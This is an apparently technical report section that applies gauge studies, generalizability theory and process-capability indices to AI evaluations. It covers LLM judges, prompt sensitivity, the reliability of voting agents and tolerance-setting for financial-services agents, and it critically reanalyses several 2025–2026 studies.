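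Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average scores, but less so for individual questions. When people marked the replies, only 73% of questions got the same mark under all 12 prompt templates. Fleiss' kappa across the templates was 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Since this kappa equals the ICC for right/wrong marks, changes within a question accounted for 19% of the variance overall and 33% on GPQA. Romanou and colleagues report a similar share, more than 25%, for commercial models. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The paraphrase test by Rabanser and colleagues can also miss changes that offset each other.

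### Why the spread grows with the number of prompts

A spread is a range, so it tends to grow whenever someone tries another prompt. A new prompt can set a new best or worst score, but it can never bring the existing extremes closer together. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is the standard deviation between prompts multiplied by Minitab's constant d₂, which the range method for gauge studies also uses. For a standard deviation of three points, this gives:

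| Prompts tried | Expected spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 15.0 points |

Sclar and colleagues found this growth in their own data. About 17% of tasks would gain at least five points of spread if the number of formats rose from 10 to 20. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.5 points overall, but the GPT-3.5 figure covers 320 formats, for which d₂ is about 5.8. Dividing each spread by its constant gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 points overall. These figures are rough because the scores are not exactly normal, but they suggest that formatting affected GPT-3.5 less than half as much as it did overall.

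Scores vary even when the same prompt is repeated. In the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a five-point spread across ten different prompts may have nothing to do with the prompts.

A variance component avoids both problems because ANOVA averages the squared deviations instead of comparing the extremes, and it subtracts run-to-run noise. Trying more prompts makes the estimate more precise without systematically making it larger.

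### Generalizability theory

A gauge study usually has one kind of appraiser. An AI evaluation may have several, because someone has to choose a prompt, a model, a judge and a number of runs. *Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for tests with several raters and tasks, extends the gauge study to this situation. Each kind of condition is a *facet*. The method has two steps:

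1. A *generalizability study* (G-study) crosses the facets, for example by running every item under every prompt, and estimates a variance component for each facet and interaction.
2. A *decision study* (D-study) uses those components to project the error of other designs, including ones that nobody has run.

The ICC from the web-research study is a special case of this approach in which runs are the only facet. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, replaced a single ICC with this approach because an auditor cannot tell from an ICC whether to add runs or models.

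Suppose an evaluator tests n items with q prompts and runs each combination T times. The variance of the average score is

variance = items/n + prompts/q + interaction/(n × q) + runs/(n × q × T)

where each word stands for its variance component. This is the earlier formula for the error of a benchmark score with two terms added for prompts. Adding items shrinks every term except the second, which only more prompts can reduce.

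For example, suppose a shop wants to estimate how often its agent approves refunds, and can do at most 1,200 runs. In a pilot study, the variance components were 0.10 for items, 0.001 for prompts, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.06 for runs. The shop has not chosen a prompt yet, so it wants an estimate that holds for any reasonable one.

| Items | Prompts | Runs of each combination | Standard error |
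|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4 | 3.9 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 120 | 10, each with every item | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 300 | 4, each with every item | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 1,200 | 10, each with a different 120 items | 1 | 1.6 points |

The best design runs each item once and divides the items among ten prompts. This gains the benefit of ten prompts without reducing the number of items. The shop still needs a pilot that runs the same items with several prompts, because the final design can't separate the interaction between prompts and items from the differences between items.

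Prompts account for 0.5% of the variance in single decisions here, but 86% of the error when the shop tests 1,200 items with one prompt. Averaging over many items removes most of the other variation but does not reduce the effect of the prompt. In the triage studies, prompts account for about 4% of the variance, but that figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a different prompt could change an average.

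### Judges, prompts and error bars in Messing's study

Messing used this method to show that the usual error bars on AI evaluations are too narrow. The April 2026 version of the paper examines AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Messing collected 141 replies that four models had given to risky requests. Three judge models labeled each reply safe or unsafe under five prompts and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

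The interaction between items and judges was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges disagreed more about which replies were safe than about how many were. Prompts and temperature each contributed less than 5%.

Messing then projected how the error would change under other designs. Doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, while using only one judge would increase it by 106%. Since doubling the items halves the terms that involve items, the 38.7% cut means those terms make up 77% of the variance. The other 23% would remain however many items Messing added, so more items alone could at best roughly halve the standard error.

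A design with three judges, three prompts and one run has a 49% smaller standard error than a design with one of each, at nine times the cost. Keeping the three judges but using five prompts and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 3%.

These percentages depend on the statistical model. The judges rated about 94% of the replies as safe, and Messing analyzed the labels as ordinary numbers, 0 and 1. A logistic model, which suits rare outcomes better, raises the interaction's share from 44% to 87%. The ranking of the components stays much the same, but the projected savings are approximate and would not apply to a benchmark with a different proportion of unsafe replies.

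A later version of the paper adds Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches under five prompts. With 100 matches, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations about as often as they should, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time. More data made the intervals narrower, but they were still centered on the results of one judge and one prompt. Averaging over all 15 combinations improved agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored answers from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

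Developers can also benefit from this kind of variation by making many attempts and reporting only the best. For normally distributed scores, the expected gain from K attempts is d₂/2 times the standard deviation. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the top scorer. If an LLM judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, and each model had the number of votes typical when joining the leaderboard, the projected gain from 27 attempts would be 41 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess). Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points, slightly below the 10 points projected for human voting.

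For agents, the harness can matter as much as the judge. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's error bars include only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing included the variation from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction between models and harnesses had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This alone adds a standard error of about 5 points (3.5 × √2) to a comparison of two models under one harness, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce it.

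### What repeated runs miss

High agreement between repeated runs can make ratings look more reliable than they are, because it doesn't account for differences between models. In the simulated ratings in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Krippendorff's alpha between runs of one configuration was .91 to .94. But run-to-run variation made up only 6.7% of the total variance, while differences in how the models ranked the responses made up 9.5%.

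Alpha is high because each model repeats its own preferences in every run. In a test of one configuration, those preferences look like real differences between the responses. The real differences make up 67.5% of the variance, and the interactions of responses with prompts and models add 17.2%. Counting both as signal gives 84.7/(84.7 + 6.7), or .93, which matches the observed alpha.

Generalizability theory uses two coefficients that count these interactions as error:

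G = items / (items + interactions with items + runs)

Φ = items / (items + interactions with items + runs + prompts + models + their interaction)

Each error term is first divided by the number of conditions it averages over. G applies when only the ranking of the items matters, because a prompt that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Φ applies when the scores themselves matter, for example when a response needs at least 3 points to pass. The tutorial projects both for several designs:

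| Prompts | Models | Runs of each combination | Ratings per response | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

Four ratings from two prompts and two models are more reliable than five runs of one configuration, but even a high G does not mean the ratings are accurate. The tutorial included a deliberate bias toward long responses that affected all three models. Because the models shared the bias, the analysis counted it as a real difference between the responses. The bias showed up only in a comparison with human ratings, where the models' scores rose by an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length.

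### Seven models and the same earnings calls

Real models can disagree much more than the simulated ones. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven companies the same 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large American firms answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero.

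On average, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% arose because some models gave higher scores than others across the board. The remaining 32.2% came from disagreements about particular calls, together with any run-to-run variation, which one run per call can't separate. The averages hide large differences between measures:

| Measure | Variance from the calls | G, average of seven models | Φ, average of seven models |
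|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | .97 | .95 |
| Integrity | 13% | .76 | .51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | .49 | .22 |
| Mean of all 13 measures | 34% | .84 | .72 |

A single model picked at random and treated as a gauge would have a %GRR of 51% (√0.26) even for sentiment, far above the industrial limit of 30%. Averaging the scores of seven models ranks the calls fairly reliably on most measures, but the absolute scores are less reliable.

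Surprisingly, the worst result was for the specificity ratio, the measure with the most explicit rule. It is the number of specific terms, such as names, dates and amounts of money, divided by the total number of words. The median number of specific terms counted ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted the words, with totals from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice as many. When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced these totals with the real word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement would therefore disappear if a program counted the words, which is easy to arrange for an agent with tools.

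The choice of model also affected the conclusions drawn from the scores. The researchers tested whether each measure was related to the firm's share price after the call. For climate risk, the estimated effect ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 across the seven models and was statistically significant for only one. For sentiment, all seven gave a significant positive effect, although its size varied. The study used inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

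### Rotating the judges

Using several models can cost no more than using one. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating the judges, with the first answer going to one judge, the second to another and so on. Each judge marks an equal share of the answers, so strict and lenient judges balance out. The last design in the refund example rotates prompts in the same way.

They tested the idea with five models that each answered 80 questions from MT-Bench ten times and also judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For two of the models, the components were:

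| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.53 | 0.39 |
| Repeated answers | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Judges | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Residual, including interactions | 1.49 | 0.83 |

Judges account for about a quarter of the variance in a single score of Claude's answers. In a benchmark score from 80 questions and one judge, they account for 97%, because averaging over the questions divides the other components by 80. The judges' share was above 94% for all five models. Differences between repeated answers contributed almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so running the same questions again would barely have made their scores more precise.

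Zhu and colleagues then gave each method a budget of five judgments per question and checked how often it picked a different winner from the full panel of five judges. Using one judge for everything led to a different winner 51% of the time, compared with 33% for a random judge each time, 27% for all five judges on a single answer, and 20% for the rotation. The full panel is not necessarily right, though, because all the judges may share a bias, which rotation cannot remove.

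### Comparing items or comparing systems

Large differences between judges do not always change how models rank. On MindEval, a benchmark of conversations about mental health, judges were again the largest source of variance in the scores, but four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. A strict judge lowers every model's score, which does not affect the models' order when the same judge scores all of them.

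The relevant components therefore depend on what the evaluator wants to compare. In the earnings-call study, differences between the items were the signal. On a leaderboard, the signal is the difference between systems, and the main threat is a judge that favors particular systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 judgments with systems as the thing to be measured. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability approaches

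systems / (systems + interaction of systems and judges)

Adding more items can't raise this ceiling, because a judge's preference for one system affects every item. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, score answers from 0 to 5. With only the six current judges, it was 0.80. When judges compared two answers instead, the ceiling rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

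Anand also nearly missed the run-to-run variation. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier replies, so 99.8% of the supposed repeats were exact copies. The component for runs was zero until Anand noticed that the replies had the same identification codes.

### How far to trust the components

Most studies use only a few prompts to estimate the effect of prompts. In the tutorial, the variance component for four prompts is 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. For three models, it is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding responses or runs barely narrows these intervals, because four prompts provide only three independent comparisons. Even if the four prompts' true averages were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, the true standard deviation between prompts could be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten prompts,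 the range would shrink to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. The tutorial recommends six to ten prompts, which are easy to write. Ten suitable models are harder to find, so a researcher may have to limit the conclusions to the models used.

The formulas also treat the prompts as a random sample of acceptable ones, which they rarely are. Researchers often write a few themselves or ask a language model to paraphrase one. Nearly identical paraphrases make the prompt component too small, and a paraphrase that changes the task makes it too large. One of Messing's five prompts for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt, but including it and marking those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error to 70%. The tutorial therefore advises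 researchers to fix the scoring rules first, vary only features that should not matter, and have two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent.

Whether variation between prompts counts as error depends on the claim. If a shop has chosen one prompt and will keep it, the average of other prompts is irrelevant, and the shop needs only enough items and runs to measure the agent it will use. A company that advertises a benchmark score as a property of its model is making a broader claim, so its error bars should include the variation between reasonable prompts. In the tutorial's example with four prompts and three models, G is .93 as a measure of how any capable model would rank the responses, but .98 if the conclusions apply only to those three models.

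## A capability index for fraud detection and cargo-deck estimates

Splitting the variance shows where an agent's inconsistency comes from, but not whether the agent is good enough to use. Factories judge this by *process capability*, which compares the spread of a process's results with the limits a customer has set. In 2026, researchers applied the idea to a cargo-deck estimator, a fraud detector and a system of voting agents. Their main figures look like factory capability figures but measure different things.

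### Specification limits, Cp and Cpk

*Specification limits* are the lowest and highest values a customer will accept. If a shop wants every refund to be within $5 of the amount due, the error (refund minus amount due) has a lower specification limit (LSL) of −$5 and an upper specification limit (USL) of +$5.

The two most common indices, as defined in NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, an entry in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, are

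Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

where μ is the average result and σ is the standard deviation of individual results. Cp compares only the widths of the two ranges. Cpk also takes account of the average, by measuring how far it is from the nearer limit. With only one limit, Cpk uses that side alone.

Suppose the agent overpays by $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $1.25. Cp is 10/7.5, or 1.33, and Cpk is 4/3.75, or 1.07. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 690 refunds per million will fall outside the limits. Removing the $1 bias would raise Cpk to 1.33 and cut that number to about 64 per million, without making the agent more repeatable.

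| Cp of a centered process | Distance from the average to each limit | Results outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3σ | 0.27% |
| 1.33 | 4σ | 64 per million |
| 1.67 | 5σ | 0.6 per million |
| 2.00 | 6σ | 2 per billion |

*Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a convention under which a process is not capable if its capability index is below 1, marginal if the index is between 1 and 1.33, and capable if it is 1.33 or above.

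### Stability, distribution and sample size

An index describes future results only if the process is *stable*, meaning that its average and spread stay the same apart from random variation. Engineers check this with a control chart. *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, shows how much instability can matter, using 100 measurements of a shaft's diameter in 25 groups of four. The standard deviation was 4.74 microns within groups but 6.11 microns overall, because the average moved between groups. Cpk, which uses the variation within groups, was 1.71. The same formula with the overall figure, called *Ppk*, gave 1.32. Only Cpk passed the cut-offs of 1.33 and 1.67 in the car industry's standard at the time.

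Steiner and colleagues recommend Ppk because customers receive all of the variation. For an agent, each group could be one day's refunds. Variation within a day would leave out most of the effect of unannounced model updates, edited prompts and new kinds of requests.

The timing of the sample matters too. In another of their examples, a cutting tool is replaced once it wears down enough to produce parts outside the limits. An engineer who measured parts only right after each replacement would wrongly conclude that the process was stable and capable. A shop that tests its agent only in the week after revising the prompt could make the same mistake if customers' requests later change.

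The defect rates in the table also assume a normal distribution. With other distributions, a centered process with a Cp of 1.33 could have as many as 6.25% of its results outside the limits (by Chebyshev's inequality, 1/4²), about a thousand times the rate in the table.

Refund errors are unlikely to be normally distributed. Suppose an agent pays the exact amount 99% of the time and overpays by $40 the rest of the time. Its mean error is $0.40 and its standard deviation is about $4, so its Cpk is 0.39. The agent misses the limits on 1% of refunds, whereas a normal process with the same mean and standard deviation would miss them on about 21%.

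NIST describes a version of the index for non-normal data that replaces the average with the median, and 6σ with the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles. For this agent, the result is 0.25. If the $40 overpayments became ten times rarer, both percentiles would be zero and the index would be infinite, although 1,000 refunds per million would still be wrong. A count of bad refunds is more useful here.

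A capability index estimated from a small sample is imprecise. NIST advises using at least 100 values. An estimated Cpk of 1.33 from 50 refunds has a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.61 by NIST's approximate formula.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, point out that a process whose true index equals the threshold will pass only about half the time. They propose raising the threshold by a multiple of the estimate's standard error. The multiple depends on the costs of approving a bad process and of rejecting a good one. If the first costs ten times as much as the second, a shop that needs a true index of 1.33 should require an estimated index of about 1.48 from a sample of 100.

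### Whether to use capability indices at all

Some statisticians would abandon these indices. The Pyzdek Institute's *It's Time to Ditch Process Capability Indices* cites a conference paper by Pignatiello and Ramberg subtitled "Just say no!" The article argues that people often calculate the indices for unstable or non-normal processes, and that suppliers can manipulate them by choosing data from a short, quiet period. A low index also doesn't show whether to reduce the spread, move the average or reconsider the limits. The article suggests that the *yield*, the share of results within the limits, would be easier to understand.

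One reader replied that the yield of an unstable process is no better as a forecast. Yield also treats every result within the limits as equally good. In the refund example, an agent that always overpaid by $4.99 would have the same perfect yield as one that always paid the exact amount. A variant of the capability index called Cpm is higher when results are close to a target, because it adds the squared distance between the average and the target to the variance in its denominator.

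Kotz and Johnson attribute the backlash to two opposite groups, people who don't appreciate statistical theory and people who demand precise analysis regardless of other constraints. Steiner and colleagues would keep Ppk but require a control chart and a histogram with it, so that readers can check the stability and the shape of the distribution. This middle position seems sensible for agents too. *Process capability indices* (2025) similarly warns against relying on the estimate without considering the sample and assumptions behind it.

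### A capability index for AI systems

The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 describes quality in AI systems but sets no concrete measures or thresholds. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a way to test one part of it, whether a system's results are correct. Their method has four steps:

1. *Set a limit.* The company turns a business need into a number, such as "catch at least 95% of frauds".
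2. *Draw a sample.* Experts name the groups that may affect performance, such as regions or types of transaction. The evaluator then picks cases at random from each group, in realistic proportions.
3. *Estimate the uncertainty.* A program redraws the sample 1,000 times with replacement (*bootstrapping*) and calculates the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the confidence interval.
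4. *Calculate the index.* For a minimum requirement, it is

index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

The index must be at least 1 to be acceptable, and anything above 2 is excellent. When the requirement is a maximum, such as a permitted rate of false alarms, the formula uses the upper end of the interval instead.

Albertini and colleagues applied the method to two systems already in use. One classifies credit card transactions as fraudulent or legitimate, and the other estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms. Neither is a language-model agent. In the cargo-deck system, an image model marks which pixels show deck floor, and a second model converts the pixel count into square meters. An estimate counts as correct if it falls within a range that an expert set for that image.

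| | Cargo-deck estimates | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 70% of estimates correct | At least 98% of frauds caught |
| Result | 35 of 42 (83%) | 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The paper concludes that the cargo system could be considered for deployment with continued monitoring, because its interval came close to the limit. Its errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same color as the deck.

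Even this cautious approval depends on how the interval is calculated. With only 42 images, an exact binomial interval starts at 68.6%, below the 70% limit. The index would then be 0.91, or "unacceptable".

The researchers also interviewed four AI practitioners, who all said they would adopt the method. All four strongly agreed with the bootstrapping step, and three strongly agreed with the index. The fourth, a research engineer, asked what the index adds when a system is so far above or below the limit that the decision is obvious. Albertini and colleagues answered that a standard figure makes such decisions less subjective. The interviews are weak evidence of acceptance, as they acknowledge, because they presented the method to the practitioners rather than having someone independent do it. Two of the four had also led the projects under test.

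A data scientist from the payments industry warned that the index is valid only if one measure captures everything the business cares about. In the fraud results, for example, the index covers only the share of frauds caught and leaves out false alarms, which made up 10,365 of the system's 19,316 alarms (54%).

### More test cases, higher index

A confidence interval narrows as the number of cases grows, so the index rises with the sample size even if the system stays the same. For a system with 75% accuracy and a 70% limit, the usual normal approximation gives:

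| Test cases | Lower end of the interval | Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.5% | 0.6 | Unacceptable |
| 300 | 70.1% | 1.0 | Minimum |
| 1,200 | 72.5% | 2.0 | Excellent |
| 10,000 | 74.2% | 5.9 | Excellent |

The system gets a quarter of its cases wrong in every row. In Cpk, σ is the spread of individual results, which does not shrink when an engineer measures more parts. Albertini and colleagues replace it with the uncertainty of the average. If a factory did the same, it could take enough measurements to get a high index for any process whose average was within the limits.

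The fraud detector's index could be 1.98 or about 5.6, depending on how many frauds the confidence interval is based on. With all 9,033 frauds in the test, the interval should extend only about 0.2 percentage points below the mean, which would give the higher index. The published interval, which gives the lower one, extends 0.56 points and would fit a sample of about 1,100 frauds. Perhaps the researchers resampled only part of the data.

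The index also doesn't measure repeatability, because the method runs the system only once on each case and then resamples the results. An agent that always failed the same quarter of its cases would get roughly the same index as one that failed a random quarter on each run.

The index is still useful for deciding whether there is enough evidence that a system's average meets a requirement. A value above 1 means that the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the limit. A company that used the method would have to set the limit before deployment and could not approve a system because of a lucky score on a small test. But the confidence interval gives the same answer in more familiar units. "Between 71% and 93%, and we need 70%" is easier to understand than an index of 1.12.

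### Converting a defect rate

A yes/no decision has no distance from a limit, so Cpk does not apply to it directly. The usual alternative starts from the defect rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. Minitab's *What is Process Z?* defines z as the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the area to its right. Dividing z by three puts it on the same scale as Cpk with a single limit:

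equivalent index = z / 3

| Wrong decisions | z | Equivalent index |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 16.7% (cargo-deck estimates) | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.9% (missed frauds) | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.135% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 per million | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 3.4 per million | 4.50 | 1.50 |

More testing makes this index more precise without systematically raising it. Both systems that Albertini and colleagues tested fall far short of the conventional factory minimum of 1.33. That minimum may be too strict for a cargo planner, but at least the index reflects how often the system is wrong.

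The conversion lets a company put yes/no decisions on the same scale as measured quantities, such as the size of a refund. It also spreads out very low defect rates, which are hard to tell apart on an ordinary percentage chart. It adds no information beyond the defect rate, because each rate corresponds to exactly one index and a yes/no decision usually has no real underlying bell curve.

The conversion also leaves out the size of each error, so a $6 overpayment and a $400 overpayment both count as one defect. The index doesn't show whether the agent always fails the same requests.

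Small samples are a particular problem because an agent may make no mistakes, which makes z infinite. The *rule of three* gives a more realistic result by setting the 95% upper limit on the defect rate at about 3/n after n trials without a defect. For 100 decisions without a mistake, this limit is 3%, which corresponds to an index of only 0.63.

### Where 3.4 per million comes from

Companies that handle many decisions often express the defect rate as *defects per million opportunities* (DPMO), where an opportunity is anything that could go wrong. The best-known target, 3.4, comes from Six Sigma, a quality program that Motorola developed in the 1980s.

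The name Six Sigma refers to a process whose limits are six standard deviations from its target. If the average stayed on target, such a process would produce about two defects per billion. But Bill Smith, a Motorola engineer, noticed that products failed more often than expected from their final tests. As John Ramberg recounts in Quality Digest, Smith attributed this partly to averages drifting from the target and allowed for a drift of 1.5 standard deviations. The nearer limit is then 4.5 standard deviations from the average, which gives 3.4 defects per million.

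| Distance from target to limit | Defects per million, no drift | Defects per million, 1.5σ drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 2,700 | 66,807 |
| 4σ | 63 | 6,210 |
| 6σ | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The drift allowance is controversial. GIGAcalculator says that the allowance described Motorola's own processes and that it is unclear how it became a general standard. Ramberg, who cowrote "Just say no!", concedes that 1.5 sigma may be a bit large but thinks assuming no drift is even less realistic. The allowance is also a rough substitute for the long-term variation that Ppk measures directly.

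An evaluator who counts an agent's wrong decisions over several months doesn't need the allowance, because the count already includes any drift during that time. Another weakness of DPMO is that it depends on what counts as an opportunity. If an agent makes one mistake for every 100 customers, its DPMO is 10,000 when each customer counts as one opportunity. Dividing the work for each customer into ten steps and counting each step as an opportunity reduces the DPMO to 1,000, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

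### Voting agents and the Six Sigma target

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report reaching 3.4 DPMO with language models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Their system works as follows:

1. A planner divides a task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions with one correct answer each.
2. Five agents perform each action separately. They can use different inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.
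3. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote.
4. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to 13.

The researchers describe tests on financial documents, customer support tickets and contracts. They report a 14,700-fold improvement over a single GPT-4o-mini agent and an 80% saving compared with expensive reasoning models.

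However, an appendix explains that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". They are predictions, not counts of observed errors, and the paper does not give the number of actions tested. The formula adds up the chances that most of the agents are wrong. For five agents with independent 5% error rates, it is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

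or 1,160 per million. For larger groups, the formula does not give the published figures:

| Agents | Published DPMO | DPMO from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The last row also assumes that 13 agents vote on every action, but the system usually stops at five. If four of the five give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without polling more agents. With independent errors, at least four of five agents are wrong about 30 times per million actions. If their wrong answers match, as the formula assumes, the system can't reach 3.4 per million. Under the 60% rule, three matching wrong answers are enough, and the rate is 1,160 per million again.

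### Errors that voters share

The calculation depends most on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently, which the paper's results give reason to doubt. About 11% of actions led to a contested vote that needed more agents. With independent 5% error rates, at least two of five agents would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions. The agents may have been wrong more than 5% of the time, or their errors may have been concentrated on the same difficult actions. The grouping program may also have split some correct answers into separate groups.

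Patel and colleagues do consider shared errors. If ρ is the correlation between agents' errors and p is the error rate of one agent, they give an upper limit of

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error with independent agents) + ρ × p

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families and say the system could tolerate about 0.99. But at 0.08, their formula allows up to 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the target of 3.4. To guarantee that target with 13 agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005.

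Other research has found strong correlations between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

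Repeated answers from one model are also strongly related. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured intraclass correlations from 0.53 to 0.97 and gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirteen votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes when their correlation, ρ, is 0.53, and to 6.6 when it is 0.08. The effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the vote, which approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero as more agents vote.

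Choosing more varied models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100, which is still 90,000 per million. Small actions such as reading a line from an invoice should be easier and may produce fewer shared errors.

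### 880,000 trials without a defect

Patel and colleagues could count errors to show that their system meets its target, but they would need a very large test. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of n trials without a defect is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0000034, this chance falls to 5% at about 880,000 trials, or approximately 3/p by the rule of three. A single defect would raise the number of trials needed to about 1.4 million. The workflows in the paper had six to eight actions each, so 880,000 actions would require at least 110,000 workflows, and someone would have to verify every answer.

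O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule of three also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, which is the stability condition again. If the provider updates a model halfway through the test, the evaluator can't simply add the earlier trials to the later ones.

Voting can work on this scale when the task suits it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided one task into a million single steps and collected votes on each step until one answer led by a fixed number. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. If the steps were independent, a million without an error would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at three per million by the rule of three, just within the Six Sigma target. But the steps all came from the same task, so the result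 is weak evidence about how the method would perform on invoices or support tickets.

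## Setting tolerances for an agent in financial services

A bank that wants an agent to decide on loans must set its own tolerance for inconsistency in each kind of decision, because the usual limits for %GRR and capability indices are conventions for manufactured parts. It must then design a test large enough to check whether the agent stays within that tolerance.

### What the published frameworks require

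*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft from September 2026, proposes a standard record, called a *profile*, for every agent that a financial institution uses. Each profile covers one deployment, meaning a specific combination of model, harness, tools and permissions. The institution would test the agent repeatedly and report measures such as task success, consistency and rule-breaking without combining them into one score. Before testing, it would also set minimum results, called *floors*. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

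The draft contains few numbers. Its two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, have profiles that expire after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. Some floors allow no failures, such as the one against invented facts in a case report. Another floor requires the agent to recognize requests outside its domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but the draft gives no figure. It also sets no maximum disagreement rate. It lists the number of repeats and the kinds of change that call for a full retest as research questions.

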